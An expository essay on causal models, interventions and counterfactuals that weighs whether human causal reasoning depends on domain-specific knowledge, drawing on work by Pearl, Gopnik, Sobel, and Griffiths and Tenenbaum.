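# Domain-specific causal models and the generality of causal reasoning in people and machines

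## Causal models, interventions and domains

Causal reasoning is thinking about what causes what. People do it when they stack books so that the pile will hold, work out why a friend is upset, or wonder whether seafood gave them a rash. It involves more than expecting one thing to follow another. *Causal Reasoning* (Lagnado, 2024) explains that to decide whether X caused Y, a person has to work out whether Y would still have happened without X. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume asked how anyone can learn that X causes Y when people observe only that X and Y go together. *Causal Learning* (Gopnik, 2024) dates the modern formal account to about 2000, when philosophers and computer scientists developed a mathematics of causal models. Psychologists then used it to study how people, especially young children, learn causes.

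People are good at reasoning about cause and effect in everyday life. This may be because they know a great deal about particular areas, such as how objects move, how illness spreads and what other people want, and can reason about causes only in those areas. Or they may also have general ways of discovering causes that work in almost any area. Gopnik lists the relation between general causal learning and this more specific knowledge among the field's open questions. The question also matters for machines, because if people can reason about causes only in areas they already know, a general-purpose causal reasoner (a system that can form and use correct causal models in areas it was not prepared for) has no human precedent.

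### Variables, arrows and rules

A causal model represents which things cause which others, and lets us work out what would happen if something outside the system changed one of them. Its usual mathematical form consists of variables (anything that can take different values), arrows from each direct cause to its effect, and a rule for calculating each effect's value from the values of its direct causes.

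The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high). The gas connection, the igniter and the presence of meat are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. Three rules do the rest:

- gas level = gas connection × knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
- how well done the meat is = flame × meat on the grill

When the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and meat is on the grill, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. The model leaves out a lot, including oxygen, even though its rule for the flame holds only where there is enough of it. It also leaves out the valve that opens when someone turns the knob. The valve is part of the mechanism, the process by which a cause produces its effect. A causal model can be correct about what makes a difference to what without describing the mechanism.

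The model is causal because of how it handles an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside. Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights a low flame with a match. To represent this, we replace the rule for the flame with "flame = 1" and leave every other rule alone. The meat now comes out rare. The knob and the gas level both stay at 3, because the effects of an intervention only follow the arrows forward. Randomized drug trials use the same idea. A person's education or health insurance normally influences whether they take a drug, but in the trial a coin flip decides, so those factors no longer affect it.

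### Seeing a low reading and forcing one

Observing a variable is different from intervening on it, and an old example shows how much the difference can matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) credits it to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. When air pressure drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and soon afterwards there is a storm. Low readings and storms therefore show strong covariation, meaning that they tend to occur together, although neither affects the other. Air pressure is a confounder here, a common cause that makes the two variables covary.

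Some invented numbers make this exact. Let air pressure be low on 30% of days. The barometer reads low with probability 0.9 if the pressure is low and 0.1 if it isn't. A storm follows with probability 0.8 if the pressure is low and 0.1 if it isn't, whatever the barometer reads. Over 1,000 typical days the counts come out like this:

| | Barometer reads low | Barometer does not read low | All days |
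|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure low | 270 days, 216 storms | 30 days, 24 storms | 300 days, 240 storms |
| Pressure not low | 70 days, 7 storms | 630 days, 63 storms | 700 days, 70 storms |
| All days | 340 days, 223 storms | 660 days, 87 storms | 1,000 days, 310 storms |

The barometer is very useful for forecasting storms. The left-hand column covers the 340 days with a low reading, and 223 of them have storms. So P(storm | low reading), the probability of a storm given that one has observed a low reading, is 223/340, or about 0.66. After any other reading, the probability is 87/660, or about 0.13.

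Suppose someone seals the barometer in an airtight box, a device that appears in *Quantum Causal Models* (2019), and forces it to read low every day. Pressure outside the box no longer affects the reading, so the arrow between them is gone. Everything else stays the same. The pressure is still low on 300 days in 1,000, and there are still 240 + 70 = 310 storms. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(x) to mean that someone has set a variable to x instead of finding it there. In that notation, P(storm | do(low reading)) = 0.31, which is the rate of storms when nobody touches the barometer.

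Both answers are averages of the same two storm probabilities, 0.8 and 0.1. Only the weights differ:

P(storm | low reading) = 0.8 × 0.794 + 0.1 × 0.206 ≈ 0.66

P(storm | do(low reading)) = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.31

Observing a low reading raises the probability of low pressure from 0.3 to 270/340, or about 0.794. If one produces the low reading oneself, the probability stays at 0.3, because the reading is then no evidence about the pressure.

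The second line also shows how to calculate the effect of an intervention without carrying it out. Anyone who has recorded the pressure can take the storm rate at each pressure and weight it by how common that pressure is. But they need to know already that pressure is the confounder, and they can't learn that from a record of readings and storms alone.

Confusing the two quantities leads to bad decisions. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) gives an example in which the students who spend the least time on their problem sets tend to get the highest grades. Aptitude may well explain both, in which case telling struggling students to work less would not raise their grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a numerical example, in which a potassium deficiency makes a woman likely both to eat bananas and to get a migraine. Her probability of a migraine is about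 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and 0.12 on days when she doesn't, but it is 0.26 whether she sets out to eat one or to avoid one, so giving up bananas would not lower her risk.

### Counterfactuals and Pearl's three levels

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened if something had been different, given what actually happened. Lagnado describes a barn in which a small fire starts and a sprinkler puts it out. To work out whether the barn would have burned down if the sprinkler had failed, one has to assume that the fire still started but the sprinkler did not respond. Someone who only saw that a sprinkler was not running might reasonably infer that there was no fire, but that inference doesn't apply here because the fire is part of what happened.

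Pearl, in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), sorts causal questions into three levels. Association covers what observing one thing indicates about another, such as what a symptom tells a doctor about a disease. Intervention covers what happens if somebody acts, such as whether taking aspirin will cure my headache. Counterfactuals cover what would have happened otherwise, such as whether my headache would have gone away without the aspirin. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but Pearl argues that the reverse fails, because observations alone don't settle what an intervention would do, and experiments alone don't settle counterfactuals. In the barometer example, suppose the pressure was low and a storm came. Someone who could control the pressure could confirm by experiment that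 the probability of a storm is 0.8 at low pressure and 0.1 at normal pressure, but still couldn't tell whether this storm would have come at normal pressure. If the conditions that produce a storm at normal pressure always produce one at low pressure too, the probability that it would have come is 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. If they never do, the probability is zero. Choosing between these answers requires the full rule for storms, including any causes besides pressure.

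### Learning a model, using one and building one

"Causal reasoning" can refer to three different abilities, and evidence about one of them is not automatically evidence about the others.

Learning a causal model means inferring its arrows and rules from evidence, which can come from watching, experimenting or what other people say. A person who sees that a lamp is lit whenever a switch is up may wonder whether someone else controls both. If they flip the switch themselves at a time they choose, that mostly removes the doubt. Gopnik reports that by age four, children can infer causal structure from statistics and from the results of actions.

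Drawing inferences from a model one already has is a separate ability. The barometer calculation required only this ability, because the arrows and probabilities were given. Everyday inferences of this kind need no arithmetic. Someone who sees the lights on in a house infers that somebody is home, but someone who has just switched them on doesn't infer this from the lights. When a test supplies the causal structure and the test-taker works out the consequences, it measures only this ability.

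People can also build a new causal model for an unfamiliar situation. Lange and Kording ask what would happen if a balloon fell onto the back of a porcupine. Most people will answer at once that the balloon would pop and the porcupine would be startled. Hardly anyone has seen this happen, so they have no data to learn from and no stored model to consult. But they know that needles pop balloons and that quills are a lot like needles, and they use this knowledge to put a model together on the spot. Lange and Kording propose that people hold more abstract causal knowledge, from which they generate particular models as they need them.

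### Domains, intuitive theories and transfer

A domain is a class of things that people think work by the same kinds of causes. The standard examples are physical objects, living things and minds. An intuitive theory is a person's everyday knowledge of what exists in a domain and what can cause what there. In the domain of objects, pushing a thing makes it move and a table holds up a cup. In the domain of minds, the causes include beliefs and desires, which people would not use to explain why a cup fell.

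According to the entry on intuitive theories in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an intuitive theory must be coherent. The facts that dogs are predators, descend from wolves and were domesticated by humans begin to form a theory because they help explain one another and much else about dogs, whereas the facts that dogs chase squirrels, lick faces and chew bones are just a list. An intuitive theory can still be wrong. Ullman (2026), in *Intuitive Physics*, describes a well-known experiment with a drawing of a ball inside a spiral tube. Many people, including physics students, predicted that the ball would keep curving after it left the tube, when it would actually go straight. Such apparent errors largely disappear when people see realistic moving scenes instead of sketches, and researchers still disagree about how to reconcile the two findings.

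Researchers also disagree about how large a domain is. Some look for fundamental categories of existence, using language as a guide. "Weighs one pound" can be true or false of any physical object but makes no sense when applied to an idea or an event, so objects form their own category. This approach gives a few very broad domains. Others borrow the list of university departments, which yields intuitive physics, biology, psychology, economics and so on, though many departments soon prove irrelevant. No one seems to have studied intuitive theories of art history, for example. Still others write about much narrower intuitive theories, such as those of contagion, academic performance, or whether a stack of blocks will stay up.

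These researchers disagree partly because they want to explain different things. Those who study what infants know very early, and may be born knowing, look for a few broad systems. Some of them call these systems core knowledge and distinguish them from the theories that people learn later. Those who study how adults explain a particular illness or a school grade have reason to define domains much more narrowly. How broadly a domain is defined affects any claim about what people can do outside a domain they know. For example, a child who understands how colds spread and then has to explain why a plant wilted is still in a familiar domain if that domain is living things, but not if it is contagion.

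In psychology, transfer means using what someone learned on one problem to solve another. It is called near transfer if the two problems are alike and far transfer if they are not. In the National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000), near transfer is from one school task to a very similar one, and far transfer is from school subjects to life outside school. It isn't entirely clear how different two problems have to be for transfer to count as far. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) attributes a century of inconclusive argument over far transfer to this vagueness, and separates nine dimensions along which problems can differ. Three concern what a person carries over: the kind of skill, the change in performance that counts as success, and how much the person has to remember unprompted. The other six concern the circumstances, including the domain of knowledge, the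 place, the time that has passed and the purpose of the task. For example, if a student learns about confounders from barometers and an hour later, in the same classroom, spots one in a hospital's records, the transfer is far in domain but near in place and time. Because studies differ along so many dimensions at once, the paper concludes that it is a mistake to look for a single figure for how much far transfer occurs.

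## The argument that causal reasoning needs a model of the domain

If a student who learned about confounders from barometers can spot one in a hospital's records, some causal knowledge carries over between domains. There is an argument that very little does. No single author seems to have stated the whole of it. Its parts come from statistics, philosophy and child psychology, and put together they look like this:

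1. Data alone do not fix a causal model, so anyone who infers one has to add assumptions.
2. People take those assumptions from their knowledge of the domain.
3. Without such knowledge, their causal reasoning fails.
4. Assumptions learned in one domain do not serve in another.

From these four premises it would follow that human causal intelligence is a stock of domain models. A fifth premise extends the argument to machines:

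5. People are the only example of broad causal intelligence.

The conclusion is that nothing yet shows that a general-purpose causal reasoner is possible.

### Three claims about how much knowledge people need

The argument has three versions, depending on what counts as knowledge of a domain. The strong claim is that people reason causally only where they already have a detailed model of the domain. The moderate claim is that they need only a rough sketch of it. The minimal claim is that causal reasoning needs assumptions beyond the data, but these may hold in any domain.

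Suppose someone faces an unfamiliar machine with four levers and a light. If the strong claim is true, they can notice which lever positions go with the light, but they can't work out which lever controls it until they know how such machines work. If the moderate claim is true, they only need to know roughly how machines behave, for instance that a lever usually does the same thing each time. If only the minimal claim is true, they could find the lever without knowing even that, by pulling one lever at a time and assuming that nothing else was switching the light at exactly those moments.

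The argument depends on the strong claim that causal reasoning requires a detailed model of each domain. If a rough model were enough, a machine could use one for each domain, or learn it when needed. If general assumptions were enough, the machine's designers could build them in.

### A second model that fits the barometer record

Suppose someone has the 1,000-day record of barometer readings and storms from the earlier example but has never heard of air pressure, which is the common cause of both in the model that produced the record.

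A model in which the barometer causes the storms fits equally well. Let the reading be low on 34% of days, for reasons outside the model. Let a storm follow with probability 223/340 after a low reading and 87/660 after any other. The two models then differ only in what happens when someone forces the reading:

| Per 1,000 days | Pressure causes both | Barometer causes storms |
|---|---|---|
| Low readings | 340 | 340 |
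| Storms after a low reading | 223 | 223 |
| Storms after any other reading | 87 | 87 |
| Storms if someone forces a low reading every day | 310 | 656 |

P(storm | do(low reading)) is 0.31 in one model and 0.66 in the other, and observing for longer won't help us choose between them.

Other candidates are possible too, because the barometer might cause some of the storms while pressure causes the rest. The record still limits the answer. On the 340 days when the reading was already low, forcing it low changes nothing, so those days still have 223 storms. On the other 660 days, we don't know how many storms a low reading would have brought. It could be anywhere from none to one every day. The probability of a storm when the reading is forced low therefore lies between 0.223 and 0.883. A million days of records would locate those limits more precisely but wouldn't bring them closer together.

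Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved a general result of this kind, the causal hierarchy theorem. It concerns Pearl's three levels of question: association, intervention and counterfactuals. A higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that agrees with the true model on all the lower-level answers also agrees on all the higher-level ones. If intervention collapsed to association, for example, observational data would be enough to determine the effect of every possible action. The theorem is that the causal models in which any level collapses have measure zero among all causal models. Roughly, a model picked at random has zero probability of being one of them, just as a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly a half.

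In some cases, experiments settle the counterfactuals as well, such as when a fair coin decides X and Y always copies X. But in general the data underdetermine the answers at higher levels. Bareinboim and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's 1989 slogan "no causes in, no causes out", which means that nobody can derive a causal conclusion from premises that contain no causal claims. Describing the system more coarsely doesn't avoid the problem, since *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to simplified models of more detailed systems.

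Mistakes in causal reasoning can reverse a conclusion. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who take a drug than among those who don't. Yet if everyone took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. This happens because the doctors are good at picking the patients whom the drug will help, and the drug harms many of the others.

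The theorem is a little weaker than it sounds. When a level fails to collapse, lower-level data cannot answer at least one question at that level, but may still answer others. The models people meet in life are also not a random sample of all possible models. Light switches and door handles come close to the exceptional case of perfect copying, because they do the same thing nearly every time.

### Assumptions that are not about any domain

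Premise 1 is correct and standard in statistics. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, treat causal inference as inherently requiring assumptions beyond those of associational analysis. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, writes that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption" that observational studies cannot test. He adds that larger samples don't make causal conclusions less dependent on these assumptions. By contrast, a statistician's initial guess about a frequency matters less as data accumulate.

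But it doesn't follow that the assumptions have to be about a particular domain, such as weather or illness. The observer of readings and storms can infer a lot without knowing any meteorology.

The obvious step is to intervene. If they seal the barometer in its airtight box and force a low reading for thirty days, they should see about nine storms if pressure causes both and about twenty if the barometer causes storms. That is usually enough to distinguish the models. They have to assume that the box affects only the reading and that they didn't happen to choose an unusually stormy month. These assumptions are about experiments, and they would be much the same in a test of a drug or a fertilizer.

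Time order also helps, but it doesn't rule out every wrong model. The mercury falls before the storm arrives, so the storm can't make it fall. That order is still compatible with the wrong model in which the low reading brings the storm.

If the observer also records the pressure, general assumptions about the form of causal models can give grounds for rejecting a direct effect of the barometer on storms. At any given pressure, storms are equally common whether or not the barometer reads low. The barometer could still affect storms directly if some other influence cancelled its effect exactly. The assumption known as faithfulness rules this out by holding that two things are never unrelated in the data because effects cancel. A preference for sparse models, meaning those with few arrows, also favours a model with no arrow from the barometer to storms.

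If there are no other confounders, three possibilities remain. Pressure may cause both the reading and the storm, the reading may change the pressure, which then causes the storm, or the storm may change the pressure, which then changes the reading. Since the pressure falls first, it must be the common cause. The observer can now calculate the correct answer, 0.31, without sealing anything in a box.

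*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) also reviews some general results about when this kind of reasoning works. If there are no hidden confounders and faithfulness holds, experiments can always reveal which variables affect which. If there are no hidden confounders, every effect is proportional to its causes, and the random variation doesn't follow a bell curve, observation alone is enough. If hidden confounders are possible and nothing else is restricted, observation alone never determines the model. Pearl calls faithfulness a "problem-independent" assumption, and the other conditions fit that description too, since none of them is about a particular subject.

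People also seem to make general assumptions. Sobel (2011), in *Domain-Specific Causal Knowledge and Children's Reasoning about Possibility*, describes an experiment in which four-year-olds saw a cause that worked only some of the time. When allowed to act, they preferred to try something previously hidden, as if they assumed there must be a reliable cause somewhere.

General assumptions such as faithfulness can fail in particular cases. A good thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature however hard the furnace is working, so furnace output and room temperature are unrelated in the data, although the furnace strongly affects the temperature. Anyone who relied on faithfulness would wrongly conclude that the furnace doesn't heat the room. Such cases aren't rare, because living bodies regulate themselves in similar ways. Cartwright argues in *Hunting Causes* (2007) that no single method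 for finding causes works everywhere, and that some systems may need methods of their own. If she is right, a reasoner with only general assumptions will sometimes go wrong, and knowledge of the domain may be the only way to tell when.

Knowledge of the domain may also matter earlier, when someone decides what to record. The reasoning about storms worked because the observer had measured the pressure, and assuming faithfulness wouldn't have shown that pressure needed measuring. Ibeling and Icard also prove that no statistical test could confirm any assumption that would generally let us infer counterfactuals from experimental results. Knowing the time order of the variables doesn't change this. A general-purpose reasoner therefore has to start from assumptions that might be wrong. Premise 1 establishes no more than this, so it supports only the minimal claim.

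### Do people's assumptions come from the domain?

Premise 2 is the claim that people get their assumptions from what they know about objects, living things or minds. Few psychologists would deny that some assumptions come from this knowledge, but psychologists disagree about whether others come from a more general source.

In Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024), the psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg calls counterfactual thinking a domain-general ability that depends on a model of the domain at hand. To judge whether one billiard ball knocked another into a pocket, people imagine the shot without the collision, using what they know about moving objects. To judge whether someone's help made a difference, they imagine the situation without it, using what they know about people. The entry on causal reasoning in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive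 Science similarly calls it a "general-purpose capability" and says that intuitive theories supply the particular models. For example, a theory of pets yields a model of one's own cat. Both accounts accept much of premise 2, but neither implies that people need a detailed model.

An experimenter can test premise 2 by keeping the data the same and changing what people know about the data. If their conclusions change, the knowledge must have caused the change. If premise 3 is true, people without the relevant knowledge will fail. To test this, the experimenter has to rule out other explanations for failure, such as boredom or a confusing task.

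Sobel reports experiments that come close to this design. Three- and four-year-olds saw a machine that lit up and played music when certain blocks, called blickets, were on it. All the blocks looked alike. For some children, two of the first twelve blocks were blickets, and for others ten were. Then two new blocks, A and B, set off the machine together, and A also set it off alone. This shows that A is a blicket but gives no information about B, so the sensible estimate of the chance that B is a blicket is the proportion of blickets among the first twelve blocks, 17% in the first group and 83% in the second. Four-year-olds said that B was a blicket about 20% and 80% of the time. Three-year-olds said so about 80% of the time in both groups.

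Sobel thinks the younger children didn't yet understand that some stable property of a block makes the machine go. They do understand that people want things for lasting reasons. So Sobel and a colleague gave the machine cardboard eyes, named it Mr. Blicket, and told three-year-olds that it lit up when it liked something. When it had liked most blocks, 93% said that it liked B, but only 44% did when it had liked few. Other three-year-olds saw the rare-blicket version with a different explanation. B was the choice of 72% when the toy was just a machine, 72% when Mr. Blicket was "thinking about" the blocks, and 80% when it "knew" which ones were blickets. Three-year-olds understand thinking and knowing less well than wanting. These comparisons make it unlikely that children did better in the liking version simply because the cardboard eyes held their attention.

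This is good evidence that knowledge of a domain can determine whether causal reasoning succeeds. It doesn't support the strong claim, though, because the four-year-olds needed so little knowledge. They had no idea how the machine worked and only had to assume that something about a blicket sets it off. That fits the moderate claim, and arguably the minimal one, since the assumption that something about a cause produces its effect is hardly specific to machines.

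Others deny premises 2 and 3 more directly. The psychologist Patricia Cheng argues that people estimate how strongly a cause acts from covariation, using the same formula in every domain. Schulz and Gopnik (2004), in *Causal learning across domains*, found that preschoolers could use patterns of dependence and independence to identify causes in both biology and psychology. They also tested patterns that conflicted with what the children already believed, such as talking that affected a machine or a switch that affected a person. Children learned these links and could design interventions that used them. The results count against the idea that children can learn only the causes that their theory of a domain allows. But the children's existing beliefs still mattered, because the unusual experiences had only a weak influence on later judgments of similar cases.

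### Do assumptions carry over to other domains?

Some child psychologists have supported premise 4. According to Sobel, some researchers in the 1990s, including Gopnik, argued that children have a separate mechanism for causal reasoning in each domain, and that these mechanisms develop independently. By 2004, Gopnik and other colleagues were proposing a single mechanism, specialized for causal reasoning, that works the same way in every domain.

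McClelland and Thompson (2007), in *Using domain-general principles to explain children's causal reasoning abilities*, reject that special mechanism. They ask us to imagine two objects attached to the ends of a pivoting bar. Anyone who sees the bar knows from everyday physics that moving one object will move the other. If a screen hides the bar, people may have to infer the connection from how the objects move. McClelland and Thompson doubt that the mind switches from physical to causal reasoning when the screen goes up. They trained a neural network to predict what happens when objects take part in events. The network learned slowly from many events, but could then classify a new object after seeing it in only a few, and its inferences about blickets resembled those of four-year-olds. (Whether prediction on a far larger scale also produces causal knowledge is now a question about language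 models.)

This dispute is about whether causal reasoning has machinery of its own. McClelland and Thompson call their mechanism "domain-general", but Gopnik's was also meant to work in every domain, so a psychologist on either side could reject premise 4. Waldmann and Hagmayer (2013), in *Causal reasoning*, use "domain-general" in the same way as McClelland and Thompson. They report that psychologists long treated causal reasoning as a special case of general abilities such as logic or associative learning, and they contrast those accounts with theories of causal reasoning in its own right.

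McClelland and Thompson's network gives the premise limited support. What it learns about one object helps with another only if the network represents the two as similar. If people learn this way, they will transfer much of their causal knowledge between similar domains and hardly any between very different ones. Jacobs and Gärdenfors (2017), in *The false dichotomy of domain-specific versus domain-general cognition*, argue that the two kinds of thinking lie on a gradual scale, with no sharp division between them. If they are right, premise 4 becomes a question of how quickly the benefit of earlier learning declines as problems become less alike. To find out, an experimenter could teach one group about causes in one domain, then test it in another alongside an untaught group that knows the second domain equally well.

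Premise 4 is plausible for facts about a particular domain, but much less so for general causal concepts. The fact that low pressure brings storms is no use in a hospital, but the idea of a confounder is useful in both weather forecasting and medicine.

The strong claim also has a problem that can be seen without an experiment. If people can learn causes only in domains where they already have a detailed model, it's hard to see how they ever get the model. They may be born with a few models, for objects and for other people, but nobody is born with a model of electricity or inflation. Most people learn about these from others, but somebody had to work them out first, starting from knowledge of other things or from general assumptions. Either way, premise 3 or premise 4 must be rejected or weakened.

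### People as the only example

Premise 5 is about breadth. Bareinboim and colleagues call the ability to learn and use causal information "arguably a distinctive feature" of our species. Pearl similarly argues that people came to dominate other species because they could change a mental picture of their surroundings and ask what would happen. Some animals may have part of this ability. Jacobs and Gärdenfors cite studies of causal reasoning in rats and of new causal interventions by birds of the crow family. These studies don't refute the premise, because the range of causes they show animals handling is much narrower than the range people deal with.

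Machines are the more serious challenge. In 2018 Pearl wrote that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before, such as banning cigarettes. Language models now routinely answer such questions. Whether they count as a second example depends on how well they reason about causes not already familiar from their training data.

Even if all five premises were true, the conclusion would be ambiguous, because "general" could describe a reasoner that needs no model of any domain or one that can build a model for any domain it encounters. Apart from the exceptional cases, premise 1 rules out a reasoner of the first kind that makes no assumptions at all. It doesn't rule out the second kind, which can use any number of assumptions and domain models. A person who learned a new trade every year would acquire many domain models, and we would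 take that as a sign of general ability.

Part of causal reasoning is already general in a fairly undemanding sense. Pearl describes a procedure that takes causal assumptions, a question and data, and determines whether the question can be answered and how to calculate the answer. Given the arrows for the barometer, it produces the weighted average that gave 0.31, and it would produce the same formula for a drug with the same pattern of arrows. But the procedure has to be given the arrows, and premises 2 to 4 cast doubt on whether anything can supply them in a domain it was not prepared for.

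The last step, from human limits to machines, is weak even if those premises hold. An example would prove that a general-purpose causal reasoner is possible, but the lack of one doesn't prove that it's impossible. When people were the only chess players, many of them relied on positions they had seen before, but nobody could infer from this how well a machine could play. If human causal reasoning turns out to be narrow, we lose one reason to expect that a general reasoner can exist. Showing that it can't exist would take a separate argument, such as a proof that no set of assumptions could work across enough domains.

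## How knowledge of a domain supplies a causal model

If premise 2 is right, people get the assumptions they need from what they know about the domain. But the premise does not explain how general knowledge about illness, for example, could become a causal model of one child's stomach ache. *Theory-Based Causal Induction* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2009) explains this in enough detail to allow calculations.

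Griffiths and Tenenbaum begin with the astronomer Edmond Halley, who noticed in 1695 that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed very similar paths, about 76 years apart. Under Newton's physics, a comet can follow a parabola and never return, or follow an ellipse and come back. So there could have been three comets on parabolas or one on an ellipse. The similar paths and regular gap made a single comet much more probable, and it returned in 1758, as Halley had predicted. Halley took the possible explanations from Newton's theory and used the observations to choose between them. They propose that people do much the same in everyday life, with intuitive theories in place of Newton's physics.

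### From a theory to a set of candidate models

Their working example is a laboratory that injects mice with chemicals to see whether certain genes become active. Somebody with a rough idea of what goes on there would know:

- what exists: chemicals, genes and mice. A mouse either gets a given chemical or doesn't, and a given gene in that mouse is either active or inactive.
- what can cause what: a chemical may activate a gene, with some probability p. A gene can't cause an injection, and one injection can't cause another.
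- what form the effects take: a chemical that affects a gene gives it an extra, independent chance of becoming active.

The parts of the theory correspond to the variables, arrows and rules of a causal model, so the theory can be used to generate models. With one chemical and one gene, there are only two possible models. Either the chemical affects the gene or it doesn't, and the prior probabilities of these models, before any data come in, are p and 1 − p.

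With two chemicals and two genes there are four possible arrows, each present or absent, so there are 2⁴ = 16 candidate models. A model with k arrows has prior probability pᵏ(1 − p)⁴⁻ᵏ. If p is 0.1, the prior probability is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, for the model with no arrows and 0.0001 for the model with all four. Someone who didn't know which of the four variables could affect which would have to consider 543 possible graphs, even after excluding those in which a variable indirectly causes itself. The same short theory would also generate the candidates for fifty chemicals and a thousand genes. Griffiths and Tenenbaum compare the theory to a grammar, which determines which sentences are possible but isn't itself a sentence.

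The assumed form of the effects can change the conclusion even when the arrows are the same. Suppose a gene becomes active with probability w₀ without the chemical, and the chemical activates it with probability w₁. In a mouse that gets the chemical, the gene is active with probability 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁). If w₀ is 0.2 and w₁ is 0.5, this probability is 0.6. Under this rule, the chemical can make activity more likely but never less likely.

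Suppose eight mice get the chemical and eight do not. The observer starts with even odds that the chemical affects the gene and treats every value of w₀ and w₁ as equally likely. If the gene is inactive in all sixteen mice, the probability that the chemical affects it falls to 0.10. If the gene is active in all sixteen, the probability is about 0.58. The injection made no difference to the results in either case, but when the gene is always active anyway, any effect of the chemical would be hidden.

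Marc Buehner and Patricia Cheng showed people how often viruses mutated with and without exposure to certain rays, and asked how strongly the rays caused mutation. When the rays made no difference, people still gave them higher ratings if mutations were common. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's model produces the same pattern. Over fifteen combinations of frequencies, its probabilities had a rank-order correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings.

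Other situations call for different rules for combining causes. In another experiment, people heard that a yellow drink raises an animal's heart rate by 3 points and a blue drink raises it by 7, and then predicted the effect of a mixture. Adding the numbers gives 10 and averaging them gives 5. Their predictions depended on whether the experimenter had told them that the drinks work through their taste or through their strength.

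### Choosing between the candidates

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise probabilities in light of evidence. When there are two hypotheses, the rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability under the first hypothesis to its probability under the second.

Suppose a child with a stomach ache considers two causes, food and worry, and assumes that exactly one of them is responsible. She knows that food often upsets stomachs, so she gives food odds of 9 to 1 over worry, which makes the probability of worry 0.1. Each day she sees evidence that is four times as probable if the cause is worry as it is if the cause is food. After one day the odds are 9 to 4, and the probability of worry is 4/13, or 0.31. After two days the odds are 9 to 16, and the probability is 16/25, or 0.64.

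Other children might start with different odds and see the same evidence:

| Starting odds of food over worry | Probability of worry at the start | After 1 day | After 2 days | After 3 days | After 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 999 to 1 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.51 |

After two days, the first two children think worry is the more likely cause, while the third still thinks it almost impossible. All three have reasoned correctly. A fourth child, whose theory gave worry a probability of exactly zero, would never change her mind, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Griffiths and Tenenbaum accept that a person with the wrong theory can reason correctly from a lot of experience and still end up with false beliefs.

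Only part of this account is specific to the domain. The starting odds come from knowledge about stomachs, but the rule for updating them would be the same for comets or genes. Griffiths and Tenenbaum describe causal learning as general statistical inference guided by domain knowledge. If they are right, premise 2 is true of many of the assumptions people make, but people also have a way of learning that isn't tied to any domain.

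### Evidence that conflicts with what children believe

The account predicts that the same evidence will convince people sooner when it agrees with what they believe, and that strong enough evidence will convince them even when it doesn't. Early experiments on this seemed to contradict each other.

In 1982 the psychologist Thomas Shultz showed preschoolers a candle behind a screen. He turned on one fan, and five seconds later he turned on a second fan while moving the screen away from the first. The candle went out. The timing pointed to the second fan, but the children chose the first, which now had a clear path to the candle. Shultz took this to mean that children care more about how a cause could reach its effect than about timing. Schulz, Bonawitz and Griffiths (2007), in *Can Being Scared Cause Tummy Aches?*, point out that the screen moved just before the candle went out, so the timing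 also gave some support to the first fan.

In *Causal learning across domains*, by contrast, children learned that talking could start a machine, and they learned this as easily as they learned causes that fitted the domain. But the evidence was very one-sided, because the machine never started by itself and talking was enough to start it with no other candidate present. When the rival explanation can hardly account for the data, it matters little that it seemed more likely at first. These experiments show that preschoolers give causes from outside the domain a probability above zero, but not how much the children's beliefs about machines weighed against the evidence.

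Schulz and colleagues therefore gave children weaker evidence against a belief that preschoolers hold quite firmly. Preschoolers know that wanting to kick a ball can make a leg move, but they typically deny that frustration can cause a headache or that embarrassment can make someone blush.

Eighty children aged three to five heard two stories. In one, a deer gets itchy spots every morning after running through cattails and one other place, which changes each day. In the other, a rabbit gets a stomach ache every morning after feeling scared about show-and-tell and eating a food that changes each day. In the afternoons the animals do other things and feel fine. Forty-eight children heard about the whole week, and the other 32 heard only about the last morning. The experimenter then asked, for example, whether the rabbit's stomach ached because it felt scared or because it ate a sandwich.

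All the four- and five-year-olds who heard about the whole week blamed the cattails for the itching, and half blamed fear for the stomach ache. Only 12% of those who heard about just one morning blamed fear. Children of about three and a half also learned about the cattails, which 94% of them blamed, but only 12% blamed fear. Younger three-year-olds showed no measurable learning from either story. The older children's beliefs about minds and bodies can explain why they treated the two stories differently. Simple association can't, because fear and stomach aches occurred together exactly as often as cattails and itching.

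It is less clear why the three-and-a-half-year-olds didn't learn that fear can upset a stomach. They may have been surer than the older children that it can't, or worse at giving up beliefs in general. Or the conflict between the evidence and their belief may have made an already difficult task too hard for them.

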